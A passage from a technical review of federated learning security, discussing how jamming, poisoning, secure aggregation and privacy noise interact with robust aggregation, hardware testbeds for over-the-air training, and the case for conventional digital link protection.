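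Secure aggregation also conflicts with robust rules, because it uses cryptography so that the server can recover only the sum of the updates. A digital server that adopts it loses access to the individual updates that Krum or a median would compare. Jamming can disrupt many of these protocols too, because they have pairs of clients add random masks that cancel in the sum. For example, if one client sends 3 + 50 and the other sends 5 − 50, the server gets 8. If a jammer blocks the second message, the server is left with 53 until the remaining clients help it remove the mask.

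Adding random noise to updates for privacy widens the spread of honest updates, so an attacker can make larger changes without standing out. If the noise has the same variance as the honest updates, the "A Little Is Enough" attack can shift each weight about 40% farther. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues treat such trade-offs between privacy, security and performance as general to the field, and add that non-IID data weaken both noise-based privacy protection and robust aggregation.

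The only drawback of retransmission is delay. If each attempt succeeds half the time, then on average 15 of 20 updates arrive within two attempts, but getting all 20 takes between five and six. A server with a short deadline will stop before then, and the missing clients will be the ones with the worst links or the ones a jammer has targeted. Bulyan is especially sensitive to missing updates because it needs at least $4f+3$ of them, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, it loses its guarantee when just two honest updates are missing.

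### Testing both layers at once

Few researchers have designed or tested the two kinds of protection together. Barkatsa and colleagues come closest, since they alternate robust aggregation with power control against clients that both jam and poison. Yao and colleagues jointly optimise each round's client groups and averaging weights in a model that includes fading channels and malicious clients but no jammer. They show that forming the groups in a fixed sequence is as good as searching over all groupings. Severi and colleagues used the most informative design of the three, testing blocking and poisoning separately and together, each with and without their defences. However, their attacker deletes messages, so the tests do not model the radio channel.

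A fuller test would run every combination of four attack conditions (none, jamming, poisoning, both) and four defence conditions (none, channel only, aggregation only, both), repeating each of the 16 combinations with several random seeds. It should report accuracy on the worst-served clients and on rare classes, plus backdoor success, because overall accuracy can hide problems in all three. Without the full set of combinations, it's impossible to know whether the two defences add up, overlap or weaken each other. The scheduling example suggests that one could weaken the other.

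### Evidence from real radios

Sahin (2022), in *A Demonstration of Over-the-Air Computation for Federated Edge Learning*, ran over-the-air training on a small set of synchronised, low-cost software-defined radios. Each client voted on the sign of every gradient entry by transmitting on one of two frequencies, and the server chose the sign with the stronger received signal. Test accuracy exceeded 95% whether the clients held similar or dissimilar data, and the clients didn't need to know their channel conditions.

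*Energy and Spectrum Efficient Federated Learning via High-Precision Over-the-Air Computation* (2022) describes a laboratory system with one server and two clients that got their timing through a cable, which sensors in the field could not do. In *Timely Parameter Updating in Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also used two clients, about 1.5 metres from the server, but synchronised them without a cable. The clients trained a network with 109,402 weights to recognise handwritten letters and, like Sahin's, sent only signs. Zhu and colleagues note that few other teams have tested on hardware, mainly because synchronisation is demanding.

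All three systems ran without an attacker. The two-client systems couldn't have tested a robust rule, because one malicious client out of two leaves no honest majority. In frequency voting, the server compares signal strengths, so a jammer that transmits strongly enough on the "plus" frequency should win every vote.

A better testbed for such an experiment already exists. Panitsas and colleagues connected 16 small computers in a 7 by 10 metre room to a server over Wi-Fi and a private 5G network, and added a programmable jammer. They recorded examples for their detector with the jammer set to disturb the links without cutting them off. They also timed real training over both networks, but reported no results for training under jamming. Shuvo and colleagues did jam real training over 5G. Their experiment provides the most direct evidence available, though it covers three clients and only the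 uplink.

No jamming attack on a deployed federated system appears to be publicly documented. The recent jamming incidents that Panitsas and colleagues mention disrupted satellite navigation for aircraft and disabled home security systems during burglaries. Federated learning is in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues cite next-word prediction in Google's phone keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank. The lack of documented attacks is mild evidence that the threat is remote for systems like these, whose clients are spread over whole countries. It doesn't rule out small attacks, because an operator would probably mistake a few dozen blocked uploads for poor reception.

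### The case for ordinary digital protection

One could object that a digital system needs none of the special radio defences. Each packet can carry an error-correcting code, a round number and an authentication tag, which is a short code computed from the contents and a secret key. A 16-byte tag adds about 1% to a 1,400-byte packet. An outsider without the key can't forge an update, and the server can use the round number to detect replayed packets and stale models. The server requests missing packets again and moves to another frequency if that fails. The outsider can then only cause delay, which network engineers have long experience handling.

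The evidence for this view is fairly good. In the 5G tests, jamming caused long delays but little loss of accuracy when the server waited for every device, and a standard internet protocol handled moderate packet loss. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, make a related point about systems that transmit only the meaning of a message. Conventional encryption and authentication work as usual if such a system keeps compression separate from transmission, but encryption becomes hard to apply and the risk of leaks grows if it merges the two into an analog-like signal. Over-the-air aggregation also gives up this separation, to save airtime.

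For phones or hospitals that can wait a few minutes per round, ordinary protection is probably the right choice against outsiders. It is less convincing for hundreds of sensors that share one receiver and must finish a round in seconds, or for a client near a jammer that can cover all its links. Encryption also leaves message timing visible, which was enough for Severi and colleagues' attacker to find the clients worth blocking.

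Some designs combine simultaneous transmission with some protection against interference. In a method that Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues describe, clients round their updates to points on a grid before transmitting at the same time, and the server rounds what it receives to the nearest valid sum. If the sum should be 7, interference of 0.4 leaves it unchanged, but interference of 0.6 shifts it to 8. Rounding restores a threshold below which jamming has no effect, but the server still can't tell which client sent which update.

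Digital protection helps against insiders mainly by identifying who sent each update. The server can then limit each client to one update per round, take a median across clients and exclude those that misbehave repeatedly, provided an attacker can't register many new clients. But a client with a valid key can still send a dishonest update. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the server received every update intact and knew its sender, which is the most that any link protection can achieve. Clients that merely reversed the sign of their gradients still lowered accuracy on non-IID digits from 93.7% to 42.3%, averaged over the defences.
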